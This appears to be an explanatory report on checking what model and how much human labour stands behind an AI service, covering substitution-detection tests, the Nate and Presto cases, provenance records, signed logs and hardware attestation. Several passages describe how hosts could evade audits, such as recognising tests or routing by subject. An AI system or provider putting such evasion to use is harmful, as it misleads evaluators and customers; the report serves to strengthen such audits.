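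A system prompt can still trigger an alarm. One Qwen host openly adds its own prompt, and *API-TAIL* flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Gemma hosts that used 4-bit weights were flagged in 2% to 53% of audits with long answers, although some of them also ignored the temperature setting. An evaluator who gets an alarm should therefore check the token count for signs of a hidden prompt before suspecting that the model was swapped. An audit costs less than 16 cents in API fees and takes two to eight minutes on one data-centre processor, so it is easy to repeat.

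### The case against relying on software tests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concluded in 2025 that "no universally applicable and robust software-based method exists" for catching a provider that tries to hide a model substitution. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, had tested most of the methods then available against substitutions that are hard to detect.

They first trained programs to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit quantized copy. The programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmarks were little better at detecting quantization. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

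Model equality testing detected 8-bit copies of the smaller models less than 20% of the time, consistent with the 7% that Gao and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B when they compared characters. It did better on larger models. But when the researchers mixed the copies with the originals so that the 8-bit copy supplied 20% of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the rate at which the test flags an honest host by chance.

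The researchers also tried the simplest check, which was to turn off random sampling, so that a model should always pick its most likely token, and compare hosts' answers with those of a local copy. Across 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly, because different processors and serving software round numbers differently, and one changed token alters everything after it.

The strongest software check compared token probabilities, which can also reveal when an endpoint changes. Hardware and software cause small variations in these probabilities, but the check's main weakness is that a host can decline to provide them. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Mistral did not offer them, while OpenAI and DeepSeek gave them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. According to the paper, protected hardware that can attest to what it runs is more promising.

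Later work has answered part of this argument. *API-TAIL* detects many substitutions at 10%, half the share at which the Berkeley researchers saw model equality testing fail, although it was tested on substitutions of different models, not quantized copies. Fang and colleagues can detect partial substitution of closed models if the share is large enough. Both had false-alarm rates that an honest host could accept.

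Detecting quantization remains mostly unsolved, and the newer tests treat some of it as legitimate. *API-TAIL* counts 4-bit weights among its honest configurations, so a host that secretly rounds the model should usually pass. The effect of rounding depends on the model and the task. In the Berkeley tests, Llama 3 70B scored the same on a set of hard mathematics problems after rounding to 8 bits, but Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. Evaluators who report on dangerous capabilities or benchmark scores can't assume that such a loss is harmless. Zhu and colleagues' test is designed to detect differences of this size, but a rejection doesn't mean much unless the evaluator knows the host's other settings.

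The Berkeley researchers also warned that a host might recognise a test and answer it with the genuine model. Ordinary-looking or private prompts make a test harder to recognise, but they don't protect against a host that routes requests to different models by subject. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that such routing can make their estimate of the substituted share unreliable.

For open models, the evaluator can avoid this problem by checking the model's identity from its replies to the safety test itself. This could work with *API-TAIL* or the rank-based test, since both work on ordinary prompts. The evaluator would first have to calibrate the test on similar prompts, because refusals and other stock phrases may give different results from normal text.

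With a closed model, the evaluator's only reference is the developer's own endpoint. Comparing a reseller with that endpoint can show whether the reseller passes on what the developer serves, which would have settled many of the doubts about shadow APIs. But it can't show what the developer serves, because if the developer moves an alias to a new snapshot or weakens some of the answers, the reference and the resold copy change together and the test still reports a match. Other ways of checking the developer, such as the keyed mark in a model's reasoning summaries that *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* describes, need the developer's help.

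## Nate and Presto: people doing the work credited to AI

An identity test can help show which model produced an answer, but in some products sold as AI, a person did the work. Researchers have long set this up deliberately in "Wizard of Oz" studies, named after the man behind the curtain in L. Frank Baum's novel. Someone secretly plays the part of a machine, often one that hasn't been built yet, so that researchers can see how people respond to it.

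In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants faced moral dilemmas alongside what they believed was an autonomous AI. A hidden assistant was playing prerecorded messages in a robotic voice. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had been simulated.

Even honest studies often report little about the hidden human operator. Riek reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments with robots, published between 2001 and 2011. Only two (3.7%) reported measuring the operator's errors. About 91% restricted what the operator could say or do, but only 11% restricted what the operator could recognise. In most of the others, the robot may have seemed to understand people better than real software would have.

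### Nate: what the US government alleges

Nate was a New York startup with a shopping app. A user who found a pair of sneakers on a shop's website could click "buy", and the app would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. The founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did all this.

In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, filed a parallel civil complaint. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges, and the account below is the government's.

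According to the SEC (2025), an employee of a prospective investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a person had to get involved. Saniger answered that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% for the company's target customers and the sites they used most. He told another investor that the average order took 10 seconds. Each firm invested $4 million within the next five weeks.

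Saniger said the lower range assumed "a user base that fairly represents the entire world", which Nate did not have. A careful evaluator might have questioned that assumption, but it would have been better to ask how many of the previous month's orders had gone through without human involvement.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York puts Nate's true automation rate at "effectively zero percent" in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. The SEC cites an internal message from June 2021 in which an employee told Saniger the rate was "essentially zero". That month, Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million.

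Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. In late 2021, Nate also started using bots, simple programs that work only on websites someone has prepared them for. Saniger had earlier told investors that bots crash whenever a shop changes its design. An evaluator who confirmed that no person had handled a later order could still have been wrong to credit AI, because a bot might have completed it.

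Saniger allegedly took several steps to keep investors from noticing. He had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. Inside the company, he restricted access to a dashboard that showed the automation rate, and he called the data a trade secret.

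An employee of one investor tried the app before the investor put money in, and the purchase appeared to succeed. But this test could show only that the order went through, which would have happened whether a person or a program placed it. If the allegations are true, repeating the test from the same email address would not have helped, because of the VIP list. An order from an account that Nate could not link to an investor would have been a fairer test.

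In June 2022, the news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The company failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and may live in Spain on a $250,000 bond. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November. The law firm describes the case as the first over claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement.

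### Presto: what the SEC found

The evidence about Presto Automation is firmer. The company sold Presto Voice, which took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) sets out the agency's findings, and Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying them. No court tested the findings, but Presto's later filings confirm the main figures.

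Two systems ran under the name Presto Voice. Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, although Presto described it as "our technology". Presto then began installing its own system at new customers' restaurants. Between October 2022 and May 2023, the company stated in five filings that Presto Voice "eliminat[es] human order taking".

In the first version of Presto's own system, software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker, often in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. The system could not process any order without a worker's help. In June 2023, Presto began a pilot of a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but people still entered about 70% of orders.

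Presto nevertheless reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that a worker in Manila entered entirely by hand still counted as a non-intervention. Several executives objected internally. One warned in January 2023 that Presto was advertising high accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

A test of order accuracy would not have uncovered this. Another executive had written a year earlier that accuracy could reach 95% or more "with humans". An evaluator who ordered 100 burgers and got 95 correct would mostly have measured how well the remote workers read and typed.

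The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the securities laws but did not fine it, citing the company's cooperation and remedial efforts (SEC, 2025). Presto had started to disclose its use of remote workers in October 2023, after it learned of the investigation. A week before the order, Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had bought its assets and would continue the business as a private company, Presto Phoenix. Presto had also ended its obligation to file the public reports from which outsiders had learned how many orders people were entering.

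### From full control to occasional help

Hidden operators can also control physical robots. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) studied how passers-by respond to a robot that seems unsure what to do. Researchers produced all of the robot's behaviour, including its apparent confusion. One drove it by remote control and used a gamepad to wave its flag, while another listened over a video call and chose replies for its screen, such as "Sorry, I don't understand".

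A remotely driven robot could look exactly the same from the pavement as one that drove itself and called an operator only when it got stuck. But a test of the first measures the driver throughout, while a test of the second measures software on easy routes and a person on the hard ones, which usually matter most for safety.

### What the law requires companies to say

US regulators continue to act against companies that exaggerate their AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought 13 such cases since 2024, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026) reports in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that industry self-regulatory bodies have also been watching such claims.

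These cases punish misleading statements, often long after the company made them. The law that the SEC applied to Presto covers an omission only if it makes another of the company's statements misleading. A company that never claims its product works without human help may therefore have little legal reason to publish how often people step in. The law firm Quinn Emanuel considers it unclear how far liability extends, because earlier cases ended in settlements. An evaluator will usually have to ask the company how much of the work people do, and then check the answer.

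### Signs of a person, and how they mislead

Response time is the easiest thing to measure from outside. If Nate's contractors were completing orders by hand, timing a few purchases from an anonymous account should have cast doubt on the claimed 10 seconds. In conversation, however, delay is a poor way to detect a human operator. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026), five operators controlled a talking robot head through three interfaces. The silences were longest when operators had to read transcripts and click on prewritten replies. The conversation flowed best when they wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke through the robot.

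So a quick reply can come from a person with good equipment, and a slow one can come from a model that reasons for several minutes. The length of a reply helps a little in telling them apart, because nobody can type 500 words in ten seconds. But a person could select a prewritten answer or approve a model's draft in that time.

Sending many requests at once can reveal a shortage of workers. If N workers each need m minutes per request and k requests arrive together, the last one finishes after roughly

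$$T \approx \frac{k}{N} \times m$$

when k is larger than N. With 20 workers, three minutes per request and 200 requests, that is half an hour. Software can also form a queue when its servers are busy, so a delay alone proves little. A large workforce may show no queue at all. According to CBS News, Saniger pitched a product capable of 10,000 transactions a day, which sounds like too many for people. At three minutes each, they would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 eight-hour shifts, and Nate allegedly had hundreds of contractors.

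Such a test is also awkward to run. An evaluator of a shopping app would have to buy 200 items. A drive-through lane takes one car at a time, so testing Presto Voice this way would have required cars at many restaurants at once.

Evaluators can instead repeat the same few tasks every hour for several weeks and look for changes at night, at weekends or on public holidays where the workers might live. In October 2021, a natural disaster in the Philippines left Nate with a backlog of purchases, according to the indictment as quoted by PhilSTAR Life. A slowdown during a disaster abroad is a strong hint that people there are doing the work, although a damaged data centre could have the same effect. Nate then set up a second call centre in Romania as a backup, so a later disaster might not have caused a similar slowdown. Daily patterns can also mislead, because a call centre with steady staffing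 around the clock would show none, while ordinary software often slows down at busy hours.

Better evidence comes from the company's internal records, such as a handoff log, which lists each time the software passes a task to a person. The evaluator should first find out what the company counts as a handoff, since Presto's definition left out the people who entered the orders. A log of exceptions could also have been empty for the first version of Presto's system, because having a worker enter the order was normal procedure. Nate's restricted dashboard suggests that a company may already have the right figures even if it refuses to show them.

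Staffing and payment records are harder to explain away, because workers expect to be paid. Suppose a company handles n tasks in a month, a task takes m minutes by hand, and the company pays for H hours of work. The share of tasks that people could have done entirely by hand is at most

$$\frac{60H}{n \times m}$$

Processing 20,000 orders by hand at three minutes each would take 1,000 paid hours, so 100 hours would cover only 10% of them. But if workers only approved each order, at five seconds apiece, they could check all 20,000 in about 28 hours.

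The records can also mislead if a company lists its operators as data labellers or customer support staff. After the 2022 news report, Saniger allegedly said that Nate used people only for jobs such as data labelling, payment risk and "edge cases". The workers may instead be on a supplier's payroll. Presto's executives knew that human agents supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, but Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much. An evaluator who examined only Presto's wage bill would have missed these agents.

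### Reporting the human share for each task

Presto's attempts to correct the record show why an average is not enough. In November 2023, it disclosed that "over 70%" of Presto Voice orders needed a human agent. A month later, it clarified that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants in the pilot, and that people were involved in every order at most of the others. Its 95% non-intervention rate also applied only to certain restaurants. The average was 85%, so restaurant staff were stepping in on about 15% of orders, in addition to the remote workers who were entering most or all of them.

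Even an honestly calculated average can mislead, because people tend to step in where the software is weakest. Suppose a system takes 1,000 orders, of which 900 are routine and 100 are unusual, perhaps because the customer has an allergy. A person helps with 2% of the routine orders and 90% of the unusual ones, or 108 orders in total. The company can truthfully say that its software handles 89% of orders alone. But that figure could mislead a customer with an allergy, because the software handled only ten of the 100 unusual orders alone.

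An evaluator with a record of each task can report results separately for routine and unusual orders, and for orders with and without human help. The record should also include what the person did, since approving an order is different from entering it. If the company keeps both the software's proposed order and the worker's final version, the evaluator can score each and estimate how the system would perform without human correction.

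## Records that say what produced each output

A record of who did each task would have settled the argument about Presto's remote workers. A fuller record could also list the model, prompt and safeguards used for each answer. Most APIs already return a few of these facts with the text.

### What providers return now

Anthropic's API returns the most detail when a safety classifier blocks a request and another model takes over. In an example from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a program requests Claude Fable 5 and gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8. The response lists Opus 4.8 as the model. A marker at the start of the content shows which model declined, which one took over, and the refusal category, here "cyber". A usage record lists every attempt, showing that Fable read 535 tokens and wrote none, and that Opus then wrote 264.

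The category is a later addition. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the marker gave only the two model names. Anthropic reported the category only when a request ended in a refusal, so it gave no reason for a successful fallback. An evaluator with June results may know that Opus answered 40 questions but not whether the biology or the hacking safeguard diverted them.

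Once a conversation has fallen back, the API usually sends its later messages straight to the substitute for about an hour. No model declines those messages, so they get no marker. A tester who counts markers may therefore find one diverted answer in a conversation that had eight. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to count from the usage record, which covers these messages too.

Streaming, in which a reply arrives piece by piece, can also mislead evaluators. If the classifier stops Fable midway, Opus writes the rest, but the first piece has already listed Fable as the model. Without streaming, the API drops Fable's unfinished text and keeps only its token count, so a red-teamer can't read what Fable had started to write, which may be what they wanted to know.

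OpenAI's responses have become less informative. *Create chat completion* still lists the model, the service tier and a "system fingerprint", which OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. A new fingerprint could show an evaluator that something had changed behind a fixed model name, but not what had changed. The fingerprint also changed whenever the evaluator altered the request's parameters. OpenAI now labels the field as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it, and leaves it out of the sample response.

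After the silent rerouting of February 2026, the developers of OpenAI's Codex made it compare the model named by the server with the one the user requested, and warn the user if they differ (*Add per-turn notice when a request is downgraded to a fallback model*). A second code change, *Feat*, added a machine-readable notice with the old model, the new model and a reason.

The tester's account can also matter. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a request can name one of three access programmes for cybersecurity work. If it names none, OpenAI chooses one based on the model and the account's permissions. Identical requests from two evaluators could therefore run under different programmes, so evaluators should record which one applied.

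OpenRouter lets customers look up a record of each answer. According to OpenRouter's *Get request & usage metadata for a generation*, the record includes the model, the host, the router and every attempt, including failed ones. It also includes the host's own identifier for the answer, which an evaluator could quote when asking the host for its logs. The record has no field for precision, weights or system prompt, so it would not show whether a customer received a 4-bit copy of a model or the full-precision version.

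Hosts that use the serving program vLLM could supply part of what is missing. By default, vLLM returns a fingerprint made from its version number and a short hash of its configuration, including the model and its quantization. But the host can replace the fingerprint with any text or switch it off. The hash also doesn't cover the weights file, so altered weights under the same name might leave it unchanged.

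### How Inspect stores a fallback

Evaluators need these facts in their own results, next to the scores. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, puts them there for Anthropic's fallbacks. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect stores the model the tester requested, the model that served the answer, and the number of requests that fell back. It adds up the fallbacks for each sample, which is one complete test task and may involve dozens of answers. The viewer shows each sample's total in a column, names the substitute model in the sample's heading, and marks each fallback answer in the transcript with a badge.

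The fallback total covers the whole sample, including grading. If Fable 5 is both the test subject and the grader, one fallback could mean that Opus replaced it in either role, and the evaluator has to open the transcript to find out which.

If no fallback model answers, Inspect by default treats the refusal as ordinary output. The agent stops and the sample is scored, typically as a zero that is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". The scoring program checks for a result, such as a stolen password or code that passes its tests, which neither a refusal nor a bad attempt produces. The score can then understate what the model can do, as with the Fable 5 scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On a test of harmful behaviour, the same refusal can make the model look safer than it is.

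Testers can avoid this with an option that raises an error for any sample that ends in a refusal. The error message gives the model, its role in the test and the category of the refusal. Inspect normally stops the whole evaluation at the first error, so testers must also set it to continue after errors. They can then report refusals and failures separately.

UK AISI still describes the category as unavailable after a successful fallback, although Anthropic now returns it, so an evaluator who needs the category should also save the raw responses.

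### A sample record

None of these records covers all four failures. A fuller one might look like the example below. An evaluator has asked an online assistant, sold as running on a model called Heron 2, to write software that steals passwords. The model and all the values are invented.

| Field | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | req-0417 | None of the four by itself, but both sides can find the exchange in their logs |
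| Time | 18 November 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | A changed version, if an alias moved that day |
| Snapshot | Requested heron-2, received heron-mini-2026-08-03 | A changed version or routing |
| Weights hash | 9f2c…a41e | A changed version, even under the right name |
| Precision | 8-bit | A changed version, if the original is 16-bit |
| Serving software | Version 3.4.1 | None of the four, but it helps to trace faults like Anthropic's compiler bug |
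| System prompt hash | 51d0…77bc | A hidden prompt |
| Router decision | Chose heron-2 | Routing |
| Classifier action | Blocked heron-2 for "cyber", sent the request to heron-mini | Routing |
| Tools | Web search offered, not used | A hidden prompt, since tool descriptions add text |
| Human involvement | None (other values: approved, edited, wrote) | A human operator |
| Output hash | c83b…09f6 | A person or filter that changed the text afterwards |

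If the assistant refused, the evaluator would know not to attribute the refusal to Heron 2, because Heron 2 never answered. The output hash is useful only if the software computes it as soon as the model finishes. The evaluator hashes the reply they received and compares it with the recorded hash. A mismatch means something altered the text on the way.

The system prompt hash shows that a prompt exists and whether it matches an earlier one, but the evaluator needs the text to know what the prompt contains.

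Records would also benefit from a field for anything that modifies the model while it runs. For example, the steering vectors and extra weights in Anthropic's short-lived plan for Fable 5 would not have changed the hashes of the weights or the prompt.

### Signing, chaining and publishing

A provider could quietly edit such a record after a scandal. Three techniques, each built on the one before, make this harder.

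The first is a digital signature. The provider creates a pair of linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Its software hashes the record R and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, \text{hash}(R))$$

Anyone with the public key can check that the signature σ matches the record R. If someone changes one character of R, the hash changes and the check fails. Only the holder of the private key can produce a new signature, so a reseller can't edit the developer's record without failing the check, and the developer can't later disown a signed record that the evaluator has kept. The evaluator must get the public key from a source they trust. *AI Attestation Receipts* (Chueayen, 2026) points out that a key that arrives inside the record shows that nobody has altered the record, but not who issued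 it.

A signed record should cover the question as well as the answer. Otherwise, a company between the evaluator and the provider could send the provider a different question and pass back the genuine signed answer to that question (Flores, 2026, *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*). The evaluator should also supply a fresh random number for the provider to sign, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.

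A signature doesn't stop the provider from deleting its own copy of an awkward record. For that, it can chain the records together. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the previous entry:

$$c_i = \text{hash}(c_{i-1} \,\|\, R_i)$$

If the provider deletes record 58, then $c_{58}$ and every later value change. An evaluator who had saved $c_{100}$ would find that it no longer matches the value computed from the log. But the provider can recompute the whole chain in moments, so only an outsider who saved one of the original values from $c_{58}$ onward can detect the deletion. A provider could also maintain two complete chains and show one to evaluators and the other to a regulator.

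A public transparency log deals with this by having an independent operator keep the list. The provider sends each signed record, or just its hash, to the operator, who adds it to a list that can only grow and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the record is in the list. Typically the operator hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which represents the entire list. Proving that a record is among a billion others takes only about 30 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte. Auditors check that the list only grows, and readers compare their final hashes, which won't match if the operator has shown them different lists.

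Web browsers already rely partly on a system of this kind for security. It is called Certificate Transparency, and it records the certificates that identify websites. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) generalises this system to signed statements about other products, mainly software.

Even a public log can't show a record that the provider never submitted. If the records are numbered, a missing one leaves a gap, but a provider can still leave out an exchange before numbering it. Evaluators can guard against this by requiring a receipt for every answer and treating any answer without one as unidentified.

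### Proposals for signed model identity

In a March blog post, *Sign your outputs*, meawoppl (2026) complained that every major AI company could sign its outputs immediately but none did. The sample responses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's current documentation still contain no signature over the answer, though proposals for such signatures have multiplied.

Proposals for such records differ in how much the provider would have to sign. A MarkTechPost article reposted by gmagazine calls for "attestable model identity", in which each response comes with a signed statement of the model, the hash of its weights, its precision and the hash of the system prompt. Its argument rests partly on rules of evidence in the United States, which allow a party to authenticate a computer's output by describing the system that produced it. That is difficult if the customer's log lists Fable 5 and the provider's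 log lists Opus 4.8.

Guan (2026) proposes in *AEX* that the provider sign only the link between a request and its answer, and that any trusted company that rewrites either one add its own signed receipt. This would expose an intermediary that inserted a prompt without permission. The scheme would fit into existing APIs with little change, but Guan says it doesn't prove which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt.

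Flores adapts a method from email, where receiving servers check whether a message really comes from the domain it names. Each provider would publish its keys, the addresses allowed to serve its models, and whether it signs every answer. If a provider has promised to sign everything, an unsigned answer is a warning sign. Under the draft, providers should also name a fixed snapshot rather than an alias, because a signed alias shows only that one of several models answered.

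Resellers and routers are especially hard to check because they both choose the model and write the record of that choice. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, propose letting the customer specify in advance which models may answer and which may be used after a failure. Software isolated from the reseller enforces the list and signs a record of what happened. Their early prototype has completed 30 live requests.

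Quantization needs its own entry because a rounded copy and its original have different hashes, which don't show that the models are related. Sharif proposes a signed record that links the copy to its full-precision parent and gives the size of the rounding errors.

The work by Birkholz and colleagues is the closest thing to a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules, published it as a proposed standard in June 2026. It covers the log but not what an AI provider should put in it. The documents by Flores, Sharif and Chueayen are drafts that individuals have submitted to the IETF. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) is another such draft, and it specifies a record with hashes of the model, the request and the response. Drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them, and several of these overlap,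 so an evaluator can't yet count on any two providers adopting the same format.

### A signed record can still be false

A signature proves that the holder of a key made a statement, so meawoppl goes too far in saying that a signed output "proves that a specific model produced a specific output". A reseller that answers with a cheap model can validly sign a record naming an expensive one, and can even include the expensive model's hash if its developer has published it.

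Tsyrulnikov sorts the fields by how a reader could check them. The evaluator can recompute the hashes of the request and the response from their own copies. They can also compare the model's hash with a published one, but a match shows only which file the provider named, not which file it ran. The evaluator has to take the provider's word for the model's name, its version and the time. The same would be true of most of the sample record above, including the line about human involvement. Even when the provider reports the model's hash honestly, it identifies the stored file, so it may not reveal that a server rounds the weights as it loads them.

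An honest provider can also sign a false record by mistake. If the software that writes the record copies the model's name from the request, the record of a misrouted request will name the requested model instead of the one that responded. Each part of the system should therefore record the steps it performs. For example, the server that loads the weights should also hash them.

Signing is still worthwhile because, as Flores observes, a company can deny making an unsigned false claim, but the person it deceived can keep a signed one as proof. If Presto had signed "human involvement: none" on thousands of orders that workers in Manila had typed, investigators would have needed only the payroll to prove each claim false. The threat of exposure won't deter an anonymous reseller that plans to vanish in three months, but it should matter to a large developer, which has a reputation to protect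 and regulators who can fine it. Stronger evidence requires a signature from something the provider can't easily control, such as protected hardware. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that ordinary server logs are "self-certifying", since the organisation that writes them can also change them.

### Secrets, privacy and cost

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to these records than they may seem. A hash of the weights doesn't let a competitor rebuild them. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing scheme, has the provider publish such a hash because it commits the provider to a specific model while keeping that model confidential. The router's decisions and the numerical precision are more sensitive, since they show where a company saves money. The category a classifier assigns could also help attackers, but Anthropic already returns it to API customers.

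Privacy is a more serious concern if the records go into a public log. Hashing hides a long, unusual request, but Guan warns that an outsider can guess a short one by hashing likely candidates. Adding a secret random number before hashing prevents this, as it does for a system prompt. The log could still show when a customer was active and which companies handled the request. Providers could avoid most of this by publishing one combined hash for each hour's records and giving each customer proof that their own records are included.

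Storing these records would have a modest cost. If each record takes up one kilobyte, a provider that answers a billion requests a day would store a terabyte a day. Engineering would probably cost more, since the router, the classifiers and the serving software would all have to write to the same record.

A provider that won't show customers the full record could show it to evaluators in confidence. But if only evaluators' accounts receive records, the provider knows which accounts to treat well, and an evaluator who buys the product anonymously gets no records. Guan's scheme has a similar problem, because the client has to ask for the signature in each request.

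The provider could give every customer a signed hash of the full record with each answer, and keep the record itself. An evaluator could then run the test from an anonymous account, reveal themselves afterwards, and ask to see the records behind those hashes. If the provider had changed a record, it would no longer match its hash. If the provider hashed each field separately, with a different random number for each, it could disclose the snapshot and the classifier's action without revealing the router's rules. An approved auditor could inspect a random sample of records on behalf of everyone else, which would keep the details private and prevent the provider from predicting which answers it would have to account for.

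## Hardware that attests to what it is running

A provider that signs its own records can sign false ones. Some processors can sign a statement of the software they are running, using a key that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to reach. This is called remote attestation, and it depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that other programs on the machine cannot read or alter. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that such hardware separates the company that runs the chip, such as a cloud provider, from the company that secures it, such as Intel. An evaluator who doubts the cloud provider may still be willing to trust the chipmaker.

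### From the chip to the answer

Suppose a host claims to serve Llama 3 8B at full precision. It starts a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The hardware hashes each piece of software as it loads, beginning with the firmware, and combines each new hash with the result so far:

$$m_i = \text{hash}(m_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{hash}(\text{component}_i))$$

The final value is called the measurement. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of protected machines, the measurement covers everything from the firmware and operating system to the application, so a change to any of them produces a different value.

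The processor then uses a private key inside the chip to sign the measurement together with a fresh random number from the evaluator. The chip maker has certified the matching public key, so the evaluator can tell a genuine processor's signature from one the host forged.

Finally, the evaluator compares the measurement with the value they expected. Anyone can calculate that value if the host publishes its source code and building the code always yields identical files. If the host publishes only the value, a match shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does.

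Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs sign a report on their own configuration, and the software in the virtual machine can check that report before it sends them any data.

The evaluator still knows nothing about the model, because the weights normally sit on a disk that the first measurements don't cover. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* explains how to include them. The hardware first measures a small program, which then checks the disk holding the inference software, which runs the model. The inference software hashes the weights and confirms that the result matches the hash recorded for that model's name. Anyone can calculate the correct hash for an open model, but for a closed model outsiders can confirm only that the name always leads to the same hash. That would still tell an evaluator whether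 the model they tested in June was the one running in September.

The attestation also needs to cover the system prompt. The host can build the prompt into the measured software, or have the software hash it and report the hash.

To tie all this to a particular answer, the inference software creates a pair of keys when it starts and includes the public one in the signed attestation. The evaluator encrypts each question with that key, so nobody along the way can read or replace it. The software uses the private key to sign each answer y along with the question x, the weights W and the system prompt s:

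$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\ \text{hash}(W) \,\|\, \text{hash}(s) \,\|\, \text{hash}(x) \,\|\, \text{hash}(y))$$

The processor checks only the software. The software supplies the statements about the weights, the prompt and the answer, so somebody has to read its code to know whether those statements are true.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

If a developer runs an auditor's test on its own machines, it sees the questions and could train on them. If the auditor runs the test, the developer has to hand over the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer send its weights, and the auditor its test code and questions, to a protected machine, which can belong to a company that neither trusts. The developer keeps the weights secret, and the auditor shows the code and questions only to a regulator, who agrees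 to them in advance.

The protected machine starts, creates its keys and publishes an attestation. The developer and the auditor each check that it is running the expected software, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted test. The machine hashes both and runs the test in a sandbox, so that the auditor's code can't interfere with anything else. It releases only one overall score. It then signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and adds the statement to a public log.

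The last stage takes place when a member of the public uses the model. Another protected machine fetches the statement from the log, loads the developer's model, and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, its audit score, the user's prompt and the answer. A user who gets a dangerous answer could take that signed statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

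If a model is too large for the protected machine, an optional first stage has the machine quantize it and certify that the smaller copy came from the larger model. According to Schnabl and colleagues, the developer can then serve the full model and use the audit of the copy as a valid approximation. But the certificate doesn't show that the two behave alike, and their own results are a reason for caution. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4% on the MMLU exam at 4 bits in the protected machine and 58.9% at 16 bits on an ordinary GPU, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. On a test of toxic answers the gap was small, 2.4% against 2.6%.

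The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, in which the model had to run on the machine's main processor instead of a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU, so a 1,000-token answer would take about nine minutes. At the paper's listed prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for a main processor without the enclave's protection.

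Anyone relying on the prototype also has to trust Amazon, which designed the protection and owned the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several companies' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This would make it harder to fake a result, but it would also make a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the weights and the questions.

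### The model tested and the model served

An attested score applies to the weights that were in the protected machine during the test, but the developer's public endpoint may run different ones. Unless the public servers also attest, the evaluator has to take the developer's word that the weights match, much as the outside testers of Claude Mythos 5 had to trust the developer that their snapshot was close to the final model.

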